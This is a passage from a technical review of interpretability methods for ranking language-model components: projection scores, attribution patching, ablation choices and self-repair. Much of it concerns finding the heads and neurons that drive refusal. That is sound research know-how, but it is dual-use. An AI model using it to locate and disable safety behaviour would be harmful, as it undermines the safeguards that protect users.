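projection score = average over harmful-prompt responses of (component's output · d)

The dot product is large when the component's output is large and points the same way as d. For neurons, the arbitrary scaling between activation and outgoing weights cancels out, as it does in the Wanda score. Because the residual stream is a sum, projections onto one fixed direction add up exactly. But each layer has its own direction, and the formula doesn't give these directions equal lengths, so a ranking of the whole network favors layers with longer directions.

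In the toy network, projecting onto the directions that later layers use would correctly give head D a score of zero, but in practice researchers estimate the direction from activity. If D's output differed between refusals and other answers, it would become part of the estimated direction, and D would score high even though nothing uses its output. A direction averaged over whole responses also includes the effects of having already begun to refuse, such as the activity that accompanies an apology.

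The score uses only responses to harmful prompts, so a component that always writes along the direction can rank high. Chu and colleagues measured the selected heads' projections at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, the "refusal heads" averaged 0.235 on harmful prompts and 0.148 on neutral ones, so more than half of the projection was present without a harmful request. In Qwen3, the gap was much wider, with averages of 0.976 on harmful prompts and 0.259 on neutral ones.

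Projection resembles a direct effect, so it also misses components that act through later layers. A head scores zero if it writes a vector at right angles to the refusal direction, even if a later MLP uses that vector to produce refusal.

Chu and colleagues found heads of this kind with a different score, the increase in attention to the word that makes a prompt harmful. In the three models where they compared projections, these "detection heads" had only about a quarter of the refusal heads' projection. The researchers also replaced the detection heads' outputs on harmful prompts with those from the matching neutral prompts. In five of six models, this reduced the refusal heads' contribution by 20% to 35% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. In Llama-3, the reduction was only 0.7%. A ranking by projection alone would therefore have undervalued heads that partly control the top-ranked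 ones.

The directions changed little when Chu and colleagues recomputed them from random samples of 80% of the pairs. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was at least 0.92 in every model. The top sets varied more, with an average IoU of 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for neurons. These figures may overstate the stability, because any two samples share more than half of the pairs.

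### Using magnitude as a first filter

Measures like these are most useful for deciding what to test. A model can have a million neurons, and testing each one on 250 prompts would take 250 million runs. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the size of the standardized difference and the sign of a probe coefficient to select about 2,000 candidates per model. They tested at most 500 of these by replacing each neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts. In the first round, only 34 to 76 neurons per model passed, so most of the candidates they tested were false positives.

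Missed neurons are a bigger problem than false alarms, which only waste some computation, because the test removes false alarms but is never run on missed neurons. Backup neurons are especially easy to miss if they stay inactive while the main neurons work. Li and colleagues therefore silenced the neurons they had confirmed and repeated the procedure twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found 38% to 78% of the final set.

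A filter is reasonable if it compares conditions that differ in the behavior, puts activations on a common scale, has a loose cutoff and is followed by an intervention. Weight size alone can be enough to discard neurons with near-zero weight after L1 training, but it is a poor way to find the neurons behind refusal. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) objects more broadly that heuristic scores tend to pick out separate heads and neurons instead of the complete circuit. Its method searches for a whole set of components at once, which takes much more computation than a filter.

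Testing a random sample of the rejected neurons gives some idea of how many important ones the filter missed. But if none of 300 sampled neurons had a clear effect, up to 1% of the rejected neurons could still have one, at 95% confidence. In a model with a million neurons, 1% would be about 10,000 missed neurons, far more than the 48 to 130 that Li and colleagues confirmed in each model.

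## How well do gradient scores stand in for removing a component?

Removing every neuron in a large model, one at a time, can take hundreds of millions of runs, so researchers try to predict most of the results. Gradient scores are predictions based on the slope of the behavior score. The slope describes the effect of slight changes, and researchers use it on the assumption that it also holds for a large change such as removal. In some settings, gradient scores identify nearly all the components with the largest effects but rank the rest very inaccurately.

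### A straight-line estimate of activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. For refusal, a researcher might run the model on a harmful request, insert one head's output from a matching harmless request, and record how far the refusal score falls. Let a be the head's original output, a′ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and M(a) the behavior score as a function of that output, with later layers free to respond. Then

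patching effect = M(a′) − M(a)

If M is smooth, its Taylor expansion around a is

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇M(a) lists the slope of the score for each number in the head's output. Attribution patching drops the higher terms and keeps

attribution score = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, saves compute because one backward pass gives the slopes for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count two forward passes and one backward pass for attribution patching to score all components on a pair of prompts. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 pairs of prompts therefore takes 300 passes with attribution patching and about 102,600 with activation patching. The gap is far larger for neurons.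 Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a single 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token.

If the replacement is zero instead of another prompt's output, a′ − a becomes −a. The score is then the negative of gradient times activation, so the measure used on the toy network is, apart from its sign, a linear estimate of the effect of zero ablation.

The method needs a behavior score whose slope is not zero when nothing is patched. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the counterexample of KL divergence, which measures how far a patch shifts the model's predictions. With no patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every slope is zero and every component scores zero. The same problem affects any smooth measure of distance from the intact model's output.

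### Scores for weights and connections

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used the same idea to decide which weights to delete from a network before training it. The method multiplies each weight w by a switch c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score as

SNIP score = |∂L/∂c| at c = 1 = |w × ∂L/∂w|

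A weight's SNIP score estimates how much the training loss L would change if the weight were zero. A researcher can use a behavior score in place of L. A weight that feeds an unused output has a SNIP score of zero, even though its Wanda score can be high. SNIP scores are unsigned, so they don't show whether removing a weight would raise or lower L.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input, and its score is

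EAP score = (change in the sender's output) · (gradient at the receiver's input)

Syed, Rager and Conmy rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges, so patching every edge takes far more computation than patching every head. Some later papers give a different formula. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, multiplies the gradient by the activation itself instead of its change. That estimates the effect of replacing the activation with zero, which can change the ranking.

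### Where the straight line goes wrong

**Saturation** makes the slope nearly zero at the starting point even though a large change would matter, as happened to heads A and B in the toy network. Kramár and colleagues found that attention often causes this in real models. Suppose a head gives 99.75% of its attention to one token, and a patch lowers that token's raw attention score by 8. The token's share of attention falls to 12%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points. To fix this, they recalculate the attention exactly and use slopes only for the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two forward passes.

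The general problem is **curvature**. The slope can change anywhere between a and a′, so the estimate can be too large as well as too small. Bigger patches usually increase the error, so whole layers are likely to be harder to estimate than single heads or neurons.

A small error in the gradient can cause a large error in the estimate when a head's direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Suppose a head raises the score by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Self-repair creates this kind of opposition. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

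**Averaging over prompts** can also hide a component's importance. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adds up each edge's signed scores within a prompt and then averages over prompts. If a head scores +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its average is zero, and it ranks below a head that scores 0.2 on all of them. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which gives the first head 0.5 and ranks it above the second. The signed average is right for predicting the overall refusal rate. Absolute values are better for finding heads that matter on some prompts, but they make random errors add to the score instead of canceling out.

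Researchers can remove false positives by patching the top-ranked components directly. To limit the risk of false negatives, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the effect of any component they overlooked. The bound assumes that effects are roughly additive, so it is least reliable for components that back each other up.

### Averaging the slope along a path

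Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the start with the average slope between the two activations:

integrated score = (a′ − a) · (average of ∇M along the path from a to a′)

The gradient score depends on which other components change along the path. If only one component changes, the score equals the true patching effect, given enough steps. In the toy network, lowering head A's output from 1 to 0.4 has no effect, but below 0.4 the behavior score falls at the full rate. The average slope is 0.4, so A's gradient score equals its single-ablation score of 0.40. Head B still gets zero, which is also its single-ablation score, so even a perfect estimate of the patching effect misses a backup head.

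Moving one component at a time uses up most of the compute that gradient scores save. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which comes to about 25 days on one GPU for each task.

EAP-IG instead moves all the components together. One form blends the inputs of the two prompts, and another partly applies every patch at once. In both forms, ten steps take ten backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that EAP-IG often selected circuits (sets of connected components) that reproduced the model's behavior better than those from EAP, though circuits from full activation patching sometimes did better than both. EAP-IG also estimates a different quantity, because each score includes the effects of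 other components moving at the same time. This is why A scored 0.625 instead of 0.40 in the toy network.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang start from the first term that attribution patching drops:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the slopes change. In the experiments, the curvature came mainly from the layers after the patched component, rather than from the component itself, such as a neuron's own activation function. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the gradient score with the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%.

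Their diagnostic compares the dropped term with the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution score|

A value of 0.1 means the dropped term is a tenth as large as the estimate. A value near 1 means the term could double the estimate or cancel it. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The overall AUC was 0.70, in large part because of the smallest patches and effects. The AUC was above 0.97 in each of the upper three quarters by size.

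The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the attribution score. A researcher can compute this term without building H, which would be enormous, by multiplying the gradient by δ to get a single number and then differentiating that number. In practice the whole calculation takes nearly three times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and correct each one.

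The main test covers the five heads with the largest true effects. The errors below are averaged over those heads and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "recipient" task, the model names the person who receives a gift.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
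| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Correcting the estimates for Pythia-410M in one step made them much worse because the patches were too large for a single correction. On factual questions, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients that vary one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

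The results look better across all heads and prompts, where most effects are small. The median error fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. For neurons, the error depends on where the researcher applies the patch. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches before the activation function but only 4.3% for patches after it, which leaves little to correct. Attribution patching was also nearly exact for sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small, with correlations of at least 0.9996 with the true effects.

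Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components. But the diagnostic already contains the correction term, so anyone who has calculated the diagnostic can apply the one-step correction to every component with no extra computation. Flagging saves computation only when the next step is a multi-step correction or direct patching.

The method scales to larger models because one calculation can cover all the heads at once. That joint calculation gives head i the quantity

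½ δᵢ · (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …)

which includes its interactions with every other head, whereas its effect when patched alone depends only on the Hᵢᵢ term. The shortcut is therefore least accurate when heads interact strongly, as redundant heads do.

### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes how the slopes pass backward through the network. It treats some parts of each nonlinear step as constants. For instance, many models use the activation function x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) at its current value and uses that value as the slope.

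At x = −1.28, this function reaches its minimum of −0.28, so its slope is zero and gradient times activation gives the neuron a score of zero. RelP uses a slope of 0.22 instead, which gives a score of 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, exactly the neuron's output. But RelP isn't always closer. If a patch changes x from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.03, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 1.09 and RelP predicts 0.88.

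When two values u and v are multiplied, RelP halves the gradient. Without this, gradient times activation would credit each value with the full product uv, counting it twice. Halving gives each ½uv, which is also the Shapley value of each when both start from zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the recipient task. The table gives Pearson correlations for the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks. These correlations measure how closely the sizes of the estimates follow the sizes of the true effects.

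| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP helped most with MLPs in the GPT-2 models. It was slightly worse for attention in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's estimates were still far from the true effects.

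Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured

faithfulness = (score with only the top k intact − score with none intact) / (full score − score with none intact)

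With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the behavior. The model has more than 450,000 neurons at each token. RelP gave better results than integrated gradients in almost every setting, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

These results suggest that circuits made of neurons don't have to be large. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same kind of behavior, while about 100 features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to earlier studies counting each number in an MLP's output as a neuron. Scoring the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

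The same pattern held when each neuron's contribution was measured relative to zero, without a counterfactual prompt. Measuring this way would be useful for refusal, where close counterfactuals can be hard to write. But the task tested grammar, and finding a good set of 200 neurons doesn't show that the neurons within it are ranked correctly.

### How a correlation of 0.98 can hide a poor ranking

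Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, 2026) checked attribution patching against full patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. The researchers scrambled the pattern in each prompt, restored one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

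| Comparison of attribution and full patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of effect sizes | 0.983 |
| Spearman rank correlation, all heads | 0.60 |
| Shared heads in the top 20 | 95% |
| Shared heads in the top 50 | 90% |
| Shared heads in the top 150 | 91% |

These numbers are compatible because they depend mostly on different heads. A few heads with very large effects can almost entirely determine the Pearson correlation and the top-20 overlap, while Spearman's correlation depends mostly on the thousands of heads with small effects.

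As an extreme case, suppose 20 of the 5,120 heads have an effect of 1, and attribution patching estimates those effects correctly. For the other heads, the effects and the estimates are both scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, but are unrelated to each other. The Pearson correlation between estimates and effects is then about 0.975 and the top 20 heads match perfectly, but the Spearman correlation is only about 0.01.

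The gradient estimates for Llama-3.1-70B also contain information about heads outside the top 150. If the top 150 had matched exactly and the other 4,970 heads had been in random order, Spearman's correlation would have been 0.09. For it to reach 0.60 with the same top 150, the rank correlation among the rest would have to be about 0.56. That is well above chance but far too low to trust the order of two heads with similar estimates.

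Attribution patching identified the 20 most important heads nearly as well as full patching did here, and patching the top 50 directly would probably have found any that were missing. The top-20 overlap doesn't help with choosing the least important heads to delete, because that choice depends on the part of the ranking where the two methods disagree. The same caution applies to a cutoff further down the ranking, such as the top fifth of heads in the study of refusal in reasoning models, because the top 150 here are only 3% of the total.

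A third use is to test whether importance correlates with another property across all heads. Errors in the ranking tend to pull such a correlation toward zero. Pinier and colleagues used attribution scores this way in 17 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.017 between a head's importance and its similarity to human brain activity. Dividing by 0.60 to allow for the errors raises this to only about 0.03, so their conclusion that the two are barely related still holds.

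They say that the two full rankings aren't interchangeable and that results from one model can't show how well the method works in others. Agreement on the top-ranked heads can be much lower. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 70% of the true top five heads but only 49% of the top 20. For factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 46% of the top five.

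The second-order correction improves estimates of effect size more than it improves the overall ranking. On the recipient task, head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at less than a quarter of its true size. The correction moved it up to 12th. With five steps, the correction also raised top-five recovery on the year task from 70% to 83%. But Kendall's correlation for the whole ranking ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 before correction, and the one-step version changed it by no more than 0.015.

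Another approach uses a few exact measurements to correct the remaining gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B. Some of these were a representative sample, and they added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. However, this correction doesn't change the order of the unchecked neurons, because it adds the same number to each estimate.

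Correcting each component's gradient score separately can change the ranking. Corrections learned for each head from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions in two models, but increased it by 52% on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not clearly improve recovery of the ten most important heads.

Someone who needs the whole ranking of heads therefore has to patch every head directly, at least on a sample of prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B that takes 5,120 forward passes per pair of prompts, which is slow but possible. There are usually too many neurons and features to patch them all, so a researcher can patch a random sample to measure the typical error of the gradient estimates, and treat components as tied when their estimates differ by less than that error.

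## Why does the ranking depend on how a component is removed?

Patching every head directly avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but a researcher still has to choose what to put in place of a head's output, because later layers always receive some numbers from the head. Researchers who choose different replacements can get different rankings even if they all measure their effects exactly.

### Five ways to remove a component

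| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts | How much do differences in its output between prompts matter? |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if its output belongs to an unrelated prompt? |
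| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched counterfactual prompt | What happens if it behaves as though the triggering property were absent? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the network do without information from it? |

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, call a method "total" if the replacement passes no information about the prompt under test to later layers. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original and so the replacement still carries some information about it.

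These methods can disagree even in a network with no interactions. Suppose the refusal score is the sum of the outputs of three heads. Head P writes 1 on every prompt. Head Q writes 0.8 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Head R writes 0.6 on requests about weapons, which make up half of the harmful prompts, and 0 on everything else. The table shows the average absolute change in the score on harmful prompts, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

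| Ablation | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | P, Q, R |
| Counterfactual, from harmless prompts | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Q, R, P |
| Mean over harmful prompts | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | R, then P and Q tied |
| Mean over an equal mix of prompts | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Q, R, P |

Each head comes first under some method. Most people would call Q the refusal head, since it is the only one that responds to every harmful request and to nothing else. But replacing Q's output with its average over harmful prompts gives Q a score of zero, because that average still contains the full refusal signal. Resample and optimal ablation have the same problem if the researcher uses only harmful prompts. The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully describe a method unless we also know which prompts were averaged.

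### Deleting information and spoofing

In real networks, the replacement value can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that later layers would have used, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make later layers respond as if the prompt were different, or it may be inconsistent with the other components' values and put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, like the ten-year-old with a driver's license. They argue that only deletion reflects what the component contributed.

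Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and a model refuses those with probability 0.99 and harmless ones with probability 0.01. The difference depends entirely on one head. If later layers lost the head's information and the model then refused every prompt with probability 0.5, the loss, measured as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, would be 0.64. If we instead insert the head's output from a prompt of the opposite kind, the model gives the wrong response with probability 0.99, and the loss is 4.50. Resampling, which inserts the head's output from a random prompt, picks the opposite kind half the time, so its average loss is 2.25. That is 3.5 times the loss in the first case, although both cases remove all of the head's information about the current prompt.

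### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest loss

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the same constant on every prompt, and chooses the constant that gives the smallest average loss. Let

g(a) = average loss over prompts when the component's output is always a

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

Now take any other total method. It inserts some value A, which may be random but doesn't depend on the prompt. Whenever A takes a particular value a, the average loss over prompts is therefore g(a), and no value of g is below g(a*). So

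loss of the other method = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*) = loss of optimal ablation

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement varies with the prompt and can preserve useful information.

Both methods in the inequality delete everything the component conveys about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the difference between the two methods' losses entirely to spoofing. The loss that remains under optimal ablation may still include some spoofing, because a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value. Zero isn't inherently neutral either. Training with dropout would make it neutral, because dropout sets random parts of the network to zero so that the rest learns to work without them, but dropout also encourages the redundancy that makes components hard to rank.

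There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, separately for each component. The mean is optimal if the loss is squared error and later computation is linear in the component's output, with coefficients unrelated to that output. Mean ablation is therefore easiest to justify where later computation is close to linear.

For refusal, the choice of prompts matters as much as the optimization. If every prompt is harmful, a constant can supply the refusal signal, as it does for head Q. Including harmless prompts prevents this, because a constant can't distinguish them from harmful ones.

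### What the choice did to rankings in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Li and Janson compared six methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model names the person who receives a gift. They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with other random names. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is the component's average output over those prompts.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Average loss |
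|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the zero-ablation loss was therefore avoidable without giving later layers any information about the prompt. This would not affect the ranking if zero ablation inflated every component's loss by the same factor. But the zero-ablation ranking differed a great deal from the counterfactual one (correlation 0.590), which suggests that the factor varied between components.

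Matched prompts limit the clash between old and new information, so counterfactual ablation is a reasonable benchmark, but it isn't ground truth. For the median component, loss was almost as high under optimal ablation as under counterfactual ablation, yet the average loss was more than eight times as high under the counterfactual method. A minority of components must account for most of that gap. Heads that copy names are likely candidates, because their counterfactual outputs contain a wrong name (spoofing). The high rank correlation can hide this gap because it depends mostly on the many components with small effects.

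The wording of the prompts also matters. Resample ablation did much more damage on this task, which uses several sentence templates, than on the task of completing a range of years, which uses one. When templates differ, the replacement brings in information about the wrong words at nearly every position. Counterfactual prompts avoid this only if they match the original word for word at almost every position. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't match this closely, because "not" shifts the words after it by one position. The requests used in refusal research vary far more than these templates, so resampling between them probably involves a good deal of spoofing.

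Li and Janson found a similar pattern when they removed everything outside a circuit. Under the older methods, an optimized circuit with fewer connections had 84% to 85% less loss than the one earlier researchers had worked out by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the improvement was only 29% at the same size. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the handmade circuit contained roughly the right parts and that spoofing had made it look bad. Good constants may instead help any circuit, which would reduce the differences between circuits. The constants may also bring out mechanisms that the intact model didn't use for the task, though Li and Janson consider this unlikely when the task is complex.

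### A case for zero ablation

Mean ablation needs a representative set of prompts for the task, which can be hard to build. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads that became active when developers trained models to reason step by step. In a pilot experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five of these heads lowered the score on a set of math competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads that were active in the model's circuits before that training.

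Park and colleagues concluded that mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. Their prompts varied so widely in length, meaning and stage of reasoning that no average seemed to represent them well. They switched to zero ablation, and they describe the difference with a simple decomposition:

head's output = average output + deviation on this prompt

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation removes only the output's deviation from its average. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on any of the head's output, including the part that is the same on every prompt.

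In the main experiments, zero ablation separated the groups, but not always in the expected direction. On the same competition problems, removing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing the older heads lowered it further, to 53.0. On a harder exam, removing reasoning heads lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6, while removing the older heads had no effect. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. This could be because the model needs those heads for everything or because the zeros put it in a state it couldn't handle, and the benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations.

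Mean ablation may show a weak contrast between two groups because they matter about equally, rather than because the method is at fault. Choosing an ablation because it separates groups expected to differ also risks building that expectation into the ranking. Park and colleagues interpret their results cautiously, treating a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal. They leave counterfactual, resample and optimal ablation for later work.

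### Self-repair lowers the scores of heads that have backups

Even a carefully chosen replacement doesn't prevent self-repair, in which later components change their output and offset part of the damage. Suppose one head adds 1.0 directly to the refusal score, but later components restore 0.7 when it is ablated, so its ablation score is only 0.3. Another head that adds 0.4 and has no backup scores 0.4 and ranks higher, even though it contributes less in the intact model. A backup component that stays inactive until the first head is ablated ranks lower still.

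McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows severed heads. On factual prompts, they ablated each attention layer using outputs from 15 other prompts. For each prompt, they compared the layer's direct effect with the total change in the direct effects of all later layers. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed ablation.

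That figure means the compensation was highly predictable from one prompt to the next, not that later layers restored 92% of the loss. The repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th. McGrath and colleagues still warn against choosing components by total effect, because that ranking doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works. They also ruled out a popular explanation from earlier research, that dropout teaches models to compensate for missing parts, because their model was trained without dropout.

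Compensation came from two sources. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduced the score of the word the model was about to choose, also reduced it less once the attention layer that promoted the word was ablated. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from these MLPs, so the 92% result is mainly evidence that they suppressed the word less, and only slightly evidence that backup components took over.

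### Rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair under less artificial conditions by ablating single heads in several model families and measuring the effect on text from training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that on some tokens the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules, and identified two causes.

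One cause is normalization. Before its final output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

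Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they regard the figure as a rough guide.

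How much normalization amplifies the rest of the residual stream depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, normalization amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word, giving the head's importance the wrong sign. Holding the normalization scale S at its original value during the ablation removes the part of self-repair that comes from normalization.

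The other cause is that a few neurons erase part of what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and this causes a neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for 10% of the tested head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate varies with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons for more than 16% of tokens.

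Rushing and Nanda think partial self-repair does limited harm to the search for important heads. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even after losing a large fraction of their effect. The ranking is less reliable for heads near a cutoff, because self-repair can hide more of one head's effect than of another's.

### The argument that nothing switches on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does have a single explanation. It proposes that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, before it is removed. On this account, ablation only lifts this opposition, and no component has to detect a failure or take over the removed component's function.

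They tested the idea on four language models that judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then set the core to a range of values and placed each value v on a scale they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

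Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Mean ablation inserts 2.5, which is a dose of 0 for both statements. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −5 and the false statement a dose of 5. Because 0 is further from 3 than 2 is, zero ablation inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" in both cases instead of removing the neuron's signal. Ahmad and colleagues also found that mean ablation is neutral only on average, because a pair with a small difference between a and a′ can receive a large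 dose.

They next measured how much each later component supported the right answer at each dose. For doses between −1 and 1, the results were close to a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, which means it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive. For example, a component with b = −0.1 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.6 in the intact model, −0.1 when the core is neutral and 0.4 when the core's signal is reversed. Someone who saw only the first and last numbers might think the component had changed its role, but b and γ are the same in all three cases.

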